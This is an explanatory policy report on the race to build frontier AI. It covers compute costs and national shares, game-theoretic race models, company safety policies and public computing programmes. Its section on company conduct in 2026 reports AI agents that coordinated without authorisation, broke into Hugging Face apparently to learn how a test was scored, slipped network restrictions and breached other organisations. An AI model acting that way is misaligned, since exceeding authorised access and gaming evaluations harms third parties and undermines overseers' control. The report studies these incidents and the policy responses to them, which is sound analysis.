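# What governments and international organisations should do about the competition to build very large AI models

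## What are countries competing over, and what can governments do about it?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Governments have joined the competition as funders, regulators and rivals. They subsidise computing centres, restrict chip sales, and have begun to discuss whether the leading developers should slow down.

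### Why the largest models cost so much

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and call the computing power behind it "compute". By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training data. Doubling both therefore takes four times the compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10^21 operations to train and its GPT-4 about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as many.

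The money goes to chips, electricity, staff and data. The chips used for training perform many calculations in parallel and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Demand for these chips exceeds supply, and new suppliers are slow to appear because a factory for advanced chips costs billions and takes years to build, as Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) explains. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people.

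Staff and data are harder to price. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) attributes Meta's trouble reaching the frontier partly to a shortage of leading researchers, since Meta had plenty of chips and data. It also points out that most training text is free on the internet. Data that experts write, label and correct by hand is expensive, and companies keep it private. Good data can partly make up for a smaller size. Stanford HAI reports that careful selection of training data helped OLMo 3.1 Think 32B match xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Those benchmarks don't measure general capability, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger model is a better one.

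Training a model is a fixed cost. The developer pays it before the first customer arrives, and it is the same whether ten people or a billion use the model. Running the finished model, called inference, costs something every time anyone asks it a question. If training costs F, the model has n users and each user costs c to serve, the average cost per user is F/n + c. Suppose training costs $1 billion. That is $100 per user with 10 million users and $1 with a billion, while c barely changes. A company with a huge customer base can therefore afford a model that a small country's national champion cannot, and Abecassis and colleagues see in this a tendency towards natural monopoly. They argue for sharing on the same grounds, because countries that train a model together split F, and each then pays for its own inference. But F covers only a single model, so a developer that wants to stay at the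 frontier has to pay it repeatedly.

The policy question arose between 2020 and 2022, when training the largest models became too expensive for universities. A well-equipped university group could still have trained a model like GPT-2 in 2019, but none could have trained one like GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. To help researchers keep access to computing power, the US Congress ordered a plan for a national computing resource in a law that took effect in January 2021. In October 2022, the US government also tried to restrict who could do this research by imposing its first broad controls on the sale of AI chips to China.

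### Three competitions under one name

Companies compete with one another for customers, researchers and chips. In October 2026 the four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, expected their capital spending for the year to total $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, breaks this down into $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total range. These figures cover the firms' whole capital budgets, including some spending unrelated to AI, but most of the third quarter's money went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Abecassis and colleagues valued the EU's commitments to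 AI computing sites at a little over €20 billion, an amount the four firms spend in less than two weeks.

AI spending has begun to strain the finances of the big technology companies. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua, and investors cut almost $900 billion from the market value of the big technology companies after the results. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, still plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity. Epoch AI points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to these developers, though Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as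 a whole. A firm that fears a rival will finish first has a motive to cut precautions, which researchers call a race dynamic.

The United States and China are competing for an economic and military lead over each other. China is far behind on hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap in model performance looks smaller, and *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) described it as narrowing rapidly. A country's lead in chips is therefore a poor measure of its lead in models.

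Other countries are trying not to depend on the two leaders. Abecassis and colleagues say a country without its own frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government can cut service, hold back the best versions or read sensitive data. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces fall behind. Their memo argues for a joint project of middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers" (states other than the two leaders with real AI resources or market weight), so they have an interest in making the alternatives look bad. A country can also limit its dependence by using several suppliers, or by keeping foreign systems out of defence and critical infrastructure.

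A country can have the industry on its soil and still depend on others. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) split the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries hold them. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign owners. Neither having a company's headquarters nor hosting its operations gives a government control by itself.

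These competitions call for different remedies. An agreement between the United States and China to slow down would leave Denmark just as dependent on foreign models, and a new European computing centre would not reduce the competitive pressure on a laboratory in San Francisco.

### Who has the compute

Politicians and commentators most often quote shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Abecassis and colleagues used these figures in a November 2025 memo, and Nicolas Miailhe, who co-signed it, repeated them ten months later in *AI race needs a brake pedal* in The Korea Times. The American and Chinese shares come from Epoch AI's calculations for May 2025, which used a dataset of large chip clusters introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

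That dataset covers a small part of the world's AI chips. A chart in the memo, apparently from the same data, shows 1,079,000 "H100-equivalents" (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip) for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7, or about 1.4 million in all. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the well-known percentages may describe only about a twelfth of that total.

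Epoch AI published a better estimate on 27 October 2026, using customs records and Chinese production data to work out where chips had gone since 2022. It found that 72% of the computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 72% isn't directly comparable with the older 75%, which is a snapshot of known clusters, because it adds up more than four years of deliveries. The American share has been rising, from 60–63% in 2022–24 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. These yearly figures come via an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. A Hindi explainer from the Indian broadcaster ABP Live also gives the 78%, and puts India's share at 1.6%.

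There is no comparable 2026 figure for the EU. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at around 5%, but that is a projection for 2031. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses electricity instead of chips and gives a similar result for the United States. Only CAICT, a Chinese state institute, gives a very different one.

| Count | What it measures | United States | China |
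|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known chip clusters | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power of chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* | Power capacity of identified AI data centres, 2024 | 67% | – |
| CAICT, as relayed in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* | "Intelligent computing capacity" | 31% | 39% |

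The CAICT count is hard to reconcile with the others. Even if a weak chip counts as much as a strong one, China received only about 18% of the world's AI chips, according to Banyan Hill's summary of the Epoch data. But the estimates that favour the United States also have gaps, mostly concerning China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing centres. Smuggling adds an unknown amount of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

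The location of machines is also a poor guide to who uses them. Chinese laboratories rent machines in South-East Asia and elsewhere, and a count by location credits those machines to the host country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. ChinaTalk's estimate in April was more than a third, so these numbers are very uncertain. A count by owner gives a different result again. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A chip that Microsoft owns in Ireland is European by location and American by owner, and the owner probably matters more to a government worried about dependence.

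### What governments can do, and what for

Governments have six main kinds of measure.

- They can pay for compute. A state buys, builds or subsidises computing power and allots it to researchers, firms or public bodies; the usual name is public compute. The EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large sites that public-private consortia would build with EU and national money, belong here.
- Several states can build a model jointly, with a shared budget and laboratory. "CERN for AI" is a label for several different proposals of this sort, after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.
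- They can require openness or limit it. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A government can make such release a condition of public money, or forbid it for a model that it considers dangerous.
- They can restrict access with export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving foreigners a technology, here chips or models.
- They can keep research exchange open through visas, joint grants and free publication, even while trade in the hardware closes.
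- They can agree limits with other states. Pacing means slowing frontier development on purpose so that safety work and oversight can keep up, and verification is the means by which each party checks that the others comply.

In practice governments combine different approaches. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, describes an American policy that expands data centres and chip factories, removes domestic regulations, and coordinates chip and mineral supplies with allies through an initiative called Pax Silica. Belfield proposes a tighter combination, in which only states with an internationally certified system of AI regulation could import advanced chips. He thinks this is workable because the supply chain is so narrow. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He concedes that the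 plan would be much less effective if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

The measures serve four aims. Safety means that powerful models do not cause grave harm, through misuse or by escaping control. Sovereignty means that a country can run its economy and defence without a foreign supplier's permission. Scientific access means that researchers outside the big companies can study and build such models. Such access was scarce before the present boom. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports that four countries had 74% of the capacity on the Top500 list of supercomputers in 2023. Fair distribution means that poorer countries share in the benefits. The United States and China also want to stay ahead of each other, and they often justify this on grounds of safety or sovereignty.

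Releasing a model openly can strengthen sovereignty but make the public less safe. Suppose a company publishes the parameters of a very capable model. A ministry in Seoul or Nairobi can run it on its own machines, and no foreign supplier can switch it off, though licences can still restrict its use (Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications). A criminal group can also download the model, remove its safeguards and keep it for good, because the company cannot recall it. Abecassis and colleagues expect that as open models approach the level at which developers already guard their best systems against theft, security agencies in the leading states will press to stop their release. That might make the public safer, but the ministry would again have to rent access from a supplier.

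## Does competition make frontier AI more dangerous?

Racing plausibly makes developers cut precautions, but governments also need to know how large the effect is and what would reduce it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this effect that researchers still build on.

### How a race wears down safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each also picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

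A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much skill counts compared with recklessness. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to differ widely, and skipping a few tests seldom changes who wins.

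Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Without this knowledge, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. To find the equilibrium, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

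- Its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if its capability lies within ε below that of its best rival, which happens with probability ε/μ.
- In those cases the team gets s (its own win) instead of s × (1 − e) (the rival's win), a gain of s × e. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

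In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s × e/μ = 1/n, and s = μ/(n × e). Since s can't exceed 1, s = min(1, μ/(n × e)), which matches the formula in the paper.

When μ = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team can gain by changing its own s. For example, a team that drops to 0.4 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 59.5%, but its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.238. With five bitter rivals, s drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the five dislike each other less, with e = 0.4, s returns to 0.5. In this example, reducing the rivalry that much therefore lowers the chance of disaster as much as removing three of the five teams. At e = 0.2, the five teams would take no risks.

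The danger increases when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(e × (n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks. The most capable team always wins, so the danger is greatest when even that team is weak.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level. Against a bitter rival (e = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1, while one that is 0.5 ahead chooses 0.5.

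The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |

In the model, the danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, meaning that capability matters much more than risk-taking in winning the race. Adding teams then makes it less likely that all of them are weak. Developers now publish benchmark results with each release, so the industry is probably closer than it was in 2013 to the case in the right-hand column, where teams know each other's capabilities.

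These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies. The model also leaves out regulators, customers and courts, all of whom can punish a careless developer, and it lets each team choose only once. It is better evidence of whether a change would raise or lower the risk than of the size of the effect.

### Would states rather hold back?

In this model a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. A government that expects a disaster to mean war or extinction might consider it worse than losing, which would change its incentives. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two rational states would both prefer not to race for artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

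One argument against racing starts from the premises of those who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If these premises are true, even the state that is ahead runs three large risks. A nuclear-armed rival has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The builders might lose control of a system that can defeat any army, since an advantage that arrives so suddenly would leave them little time to develop controls. And the few people who command a working system could overpower the rest of their own state, which makes a coup easier.

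Whether restraint is possible then depends on the payoffs. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices. The trust-dilemma numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, reading the column player's payoff first, as their argument requires. The 12 is added here to turn the same game into a prisoner's dilemma.

| This state's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
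| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 in a trust dilemma, 12 in a prisoner's dilemma | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1. In a trust dilemma, a state does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (a payoff of 10 rather than 2), and by racing if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 1/9. This threshold is low because racing while the rival holds back yields only 2. If it yielded 9, p would have to be greater than 1/2.

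Whether restraint holds depends mainly on how much a sole winner would gain and how confident each side is that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which restraint fails. The United States puts the risk of losing control at 10%, but believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. A government that considers a Chinese lead as bad as losing control will then go ahead. Their case for cooperation therefore requires a way for each side to verify what the other is doing. It also applies only to governments that accept its premises, which excludes any that think AI will be easy to control or expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did.

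Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when each game applies. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four variables decide which choice pays:

- The capability gap is the distance between the leader and the laggard, with 0 for equals.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
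- The cost of lost control is counted in multiples of the value of a safe win, and can be greater than 1.
- Uncertainty is the degree to which luck, and not the gap, decides who wins.

These values lead to one of four situations. Both states pause if they fear a loss of control enough. Both race if they fear it less than they fear the rival's lead. Between these extremes, they face a coordination problem like the trust dilemma, where both would rather pause together but each worries that the other won't. In the fourth situation, only the leader pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and doesn't need to take the risk, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake.

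The formulas in the appendix show how much the gap matters. With the full winner's advantage and low uncertainty (0.1), racing is the only stable outcome for two equal states if lost control costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times that value, both pause, and between the two figures they face the coordination problem. If one state has a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races at a cost of 2 times the value of a safe win, although equal states could still have agreed to pause at that cost. The laggard also pauses once the cost reaches about 3.6 times that value.

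All these thresholds depend on an assumed 15% chance of catastrophe when a racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues based this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38–51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, while the figure in the model should be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. Median estimates of extinction itself are often around 5%, and at that level of risk the cost at which two equal states could agree to pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also assumes that a pause carries no risk and that one of the two states still wins after a joint pause. Its "pause" therefore means very careful development, and its results offer little evidence about a lasting ban.

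Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They point to opinion polls, open letters, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. But President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Its thresholds help show what a moratorium would require, but its claim that governments are approaching them is much weaker.

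### How the companies behaved in 2026

Companies make the daily decisions about testing and release, and their conduct in 2026 gives evidence for both sides. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a policy that set out capability levels and the protections each would require. The company promised to pause if its models reached a level before the protections were in place. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that promise.

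Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses reasoning similar to that of a race model. The total risk depends on all developers, so if one stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances. The company therefore committed itself to some measures whatever its rivals do, such as its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, and turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic will adopt stronger protections only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. This is close to the equilibrium with full information, in which the leader can take as many precautions as its lead allows.

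Commentators disagree about how big a change this was. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. It first covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version it let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had never thought a pause likely. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* considered the change massive, replying that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional and could have written the condition into it openly. Both can be right, since even a promise with a condition in a footnote is more embarrassing to break than no promise at all. By Anthropic's own account, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead.

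Anthropic had another motive for changing its policy that had little to do with rivals. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level triggered very expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. The new policy replaces these triggers with regular risk reports, though Anthropic still largely judges itself. Anthropic also promises to try to match any competitor that introduces a more effective protection at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as a "race to the top", but they fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promises and leave out the reports.

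Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Later that year, OpenAI did slow down, after its systems attacked another company.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. *Superintelligence and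 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the METR report and OpenAI's own account as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules when this earns them a reward.

OpenAI responded by stopping part of its training for two weeks. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got past network restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

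Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It took these steps six months after giving up its promise to pause.

So a leading company can stop despite competition, but all these pauses followed accidents. By then the harm from losing control was real, and the company responsible bore part of it in lost trust and official attention. The models cover the harder case of stopping before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI didn't stop everything either, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. A few weeks' delay also sets a company near the front back less than an open-ended halt would. Two companies over eight months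 can't settle the matter, but their behaviour is consistent with developers giving up some speed once they have seen the danger and otherwise continuing to compete.

### Is there really a race between states?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China doesn't talk or act that way in public, and neither country has secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. The researchers regard a race as extremely dangerous and fear that American talk of a race could start one.

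Chinese planning documents put little emphasis on building human-level general AI or superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, mentions neither, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore paths to general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build general AI would require.

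Many Americans think China is racing the US to build advanced AI. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that American-linked actors created and spread almost all of this story. In April 2026 he and three co-authors published *When the chips are down*, which examines the part technology companies played, and one of them summarised the research in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had a secret project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official came to regard this as a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would give China the lead. Scale AI and Palantir both called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. AI Now Institute's *AI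 Arms Race 2.0* also calls the race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government support.

A company can profit from a true warning, so these motives don't show that the warning is false. Some evidence also supports the warning. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build human-level AI. Roussel and colleagues report that in October 2025 the American Enterprise Institute pointed to Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Public plans also wouldn't reveal a secret programme. On the fairest reading, Chinese companies are competing hard, but nobody has produced good evidence of a Chinese state race to superintelligence.

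Whether China is racing matters less for the danger than it may seem. Companies are competing whatever Beijing intends, as the largest technology firms' spending shows, and in a trust dilemma a state races because of what it believes about its rival. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, Washington should hold back unless it puts the chance of Chinese restraint below one in nine. Officials who have heard for years that China is racing as fast as it can may well put it lower than that. Some Chinese advocates of safety rules face the same problem in reverse. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the new US AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had made their work much harder.

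### Can a big lead make the leader safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would buy time for safety. In his view, the country could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the critical moment, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. The models partly support this argument. With full information, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so it rises with the gap, Δ. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader that is well ahead often pauses.

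But the leader has to want to use its lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration worries about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. The lead also has to last. Katzke and Futerman point out that if spies can steal the leading state's work, its rival keeps up, but if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force. A wide gap can also tempt a state that is behind to take the risks that the leader has given up.

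A national lead is also different from a company's lead. The United States has several times China's computing power (see the previous section), but this doesn't put OpenAI far ahead of Anthropic or Google. If three American developers are level, each still has a reason to hurry, however far behind China is. The argument works only if the government stops its own companies from racing each other, by law or by merging their projects. Few people who want to beat China propose this.

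### Does rivalry protect against a monopoly of power?

The models above include only the harms from disasters and lost races. In them, the best number of developers is one, since a monopolist has nobody to race. Many people would still find a monopoly alarming, because a single company or government with the most powerful AI could dictate terms to everyone else, whereas rivals at least limit each other's power.

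Katzke and Futerman share the fear of concentrated power but draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, the race ends in a monopoly. Competition only determines who wins it, and makes it more likely that the winner built its system in a hurry and without public oversight. An American victory might not save democracy either, because a few people in the United States would then hold power over the rest.

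The argument that competition prevents a monopoly depends on whether the leading developer would gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually and spreads between countries, several of them can stay roughly level, and competition does prevent a monopoly. But then coming second is not a catastrophe, and there is less reason to race for first place. A government can't easily claim both that second place means defeat and that competition will keep power spread out. Anyone who wants fewer developers still has to explain who would control the remaining ones. This question applies directly to proposals for a joint international laboratory.

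### What a policy can change

Governments can't do much about μ, because how much competitors gain from recklessness depends largely on the technology. They have more influence over the number of competitors, how hostile those competitors are to each other, what they know, and the size of the gap.

In most versions of the model, having fewer competitors reduces the danger, but removing one helps more when there are few to begin with. For teams that know nothing, with μ = 1 and full enmity, going from five teams to four raises safety only from 0.2 to 0.25, while going from three to two raises it from 0.33 to 0.5. Persuading one of many developers to merge with another therefore achieves little, and a joint project would have to absorb most of the field to make a large difference.

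Enmity falls when losing is less harmful. A leader could promise to share medical advances, income or access to its models, so that its rivals also gain something if it wins safely. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the harm that lost control must cause before two equal states could agree to pause, from about 1.6 to 0.8. This may be the most attractive of the four, because it reduces the danger without anyone having to stop or to trust a monopolist. But rivals have to believe the promise, and they may not if they expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage.

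In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers are less careful when they know how close a rival is. Yet states in a trust dilemma need to know whether the other side is holding back. An inspection system should therefore reveal as much as possible about precautions and as little as possible about capability. This is difficult because the same chips, power use and test results give evidence of both. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy about capability can hinder trust.

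A government can widen the gap by helping its own developers or by holding back a rival's, for instance with export controls. Either can backfire if it also makes the rival more hostile. Suppose a chip embargo widens the leader's gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. With full information, the leader's safety level, Δ/e, falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. Although the leader is further ahead, it has to be less careful because the rival will now take greater risks to catch up.

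## What does publicly funded computing power buy?

Public compute does little to change the race between the leading developers, but it lets universities, small companies and public bodies do AI work that they couldn't otherwise afford. The best documented example, Switzerland's Apertus model, was trained with about one seventy-fourth of the compute used in the largest frontier training run with a published estimate. Whether public compute is worth the money therefore depends on what people can do with that amount of compute.

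### How a state supplies it

A state can own a supercomputer, such as Switzerland's Alps at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). The owner pays most of the cost at the start, so the cost of each hour of use depends on how busy the machine is. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $50,000 and last five years, or 43,800 hours. Each hour of use then costs $1.14 before electricity if the chip is never idle, and $2.28 if it is idle half the time.

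A state can also rent computing time from cloud companies. This is quicker than building its own computers and easier to stop, but the price includes their profit. Or it can subsidise chip-hours, as India does, by paying part of the bill when users rent from a private provider. This excludes anyone who can't pay the rest.

Finally, companies can contribute computing capacity. A government could require this, for example as a condition of permission to build a data centre. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) instead relies on voluntary contributions from partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). Donated capacity costs the taxpayer little, but the donor decides how much to give and when to stop.

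### From application to use

In the UK, researchers and companies apply for time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR) through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder. New teams start with UKRI's *AIRR Gateway route*, which offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so the full award is enough to run fewer than five chips continuously for those three months. Businesses of any size, charities and research organisations can apply, but only research organisations can use the time for fundamental research.

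A team that needs more can then apply for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. UKRI expects the team to have shown on a smaller award that its project works and scales up, because a program that runs well on four chips can stall on several hundred. A team that hasn't shown this must do so in the first month before UKRI releases the rest of the hours. For one round, UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route* set a deadline of 16 January 2026 and start dates between 16 February and 13 March. UKRI has tried out distributed peer review for these awards, in which applicants assess each other's proposals.

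The largest award covers continuous use of about 34 chips for six months. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but it is only a fortieth of the computing time used in the main Apertus training run.

NAIRR takes proposals of up to three pages at any time and reviews them about once a month, according to the NAIRR Pilot. Under the 2024 rules in the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who applied by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the following month. If the machine they wanted was full, NAIRR moved the project to another one. That gets people started quickly, though some have to adapt their code to hardware they didn't choose.

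### Five national programmes

The United States has the most AI compute of any country, but its public programme is modest. In January 2021, Congress ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which was published two years later with a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, connecting researchers to existing public machines and to resources contributed by companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the pilot, counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over two and a half years.

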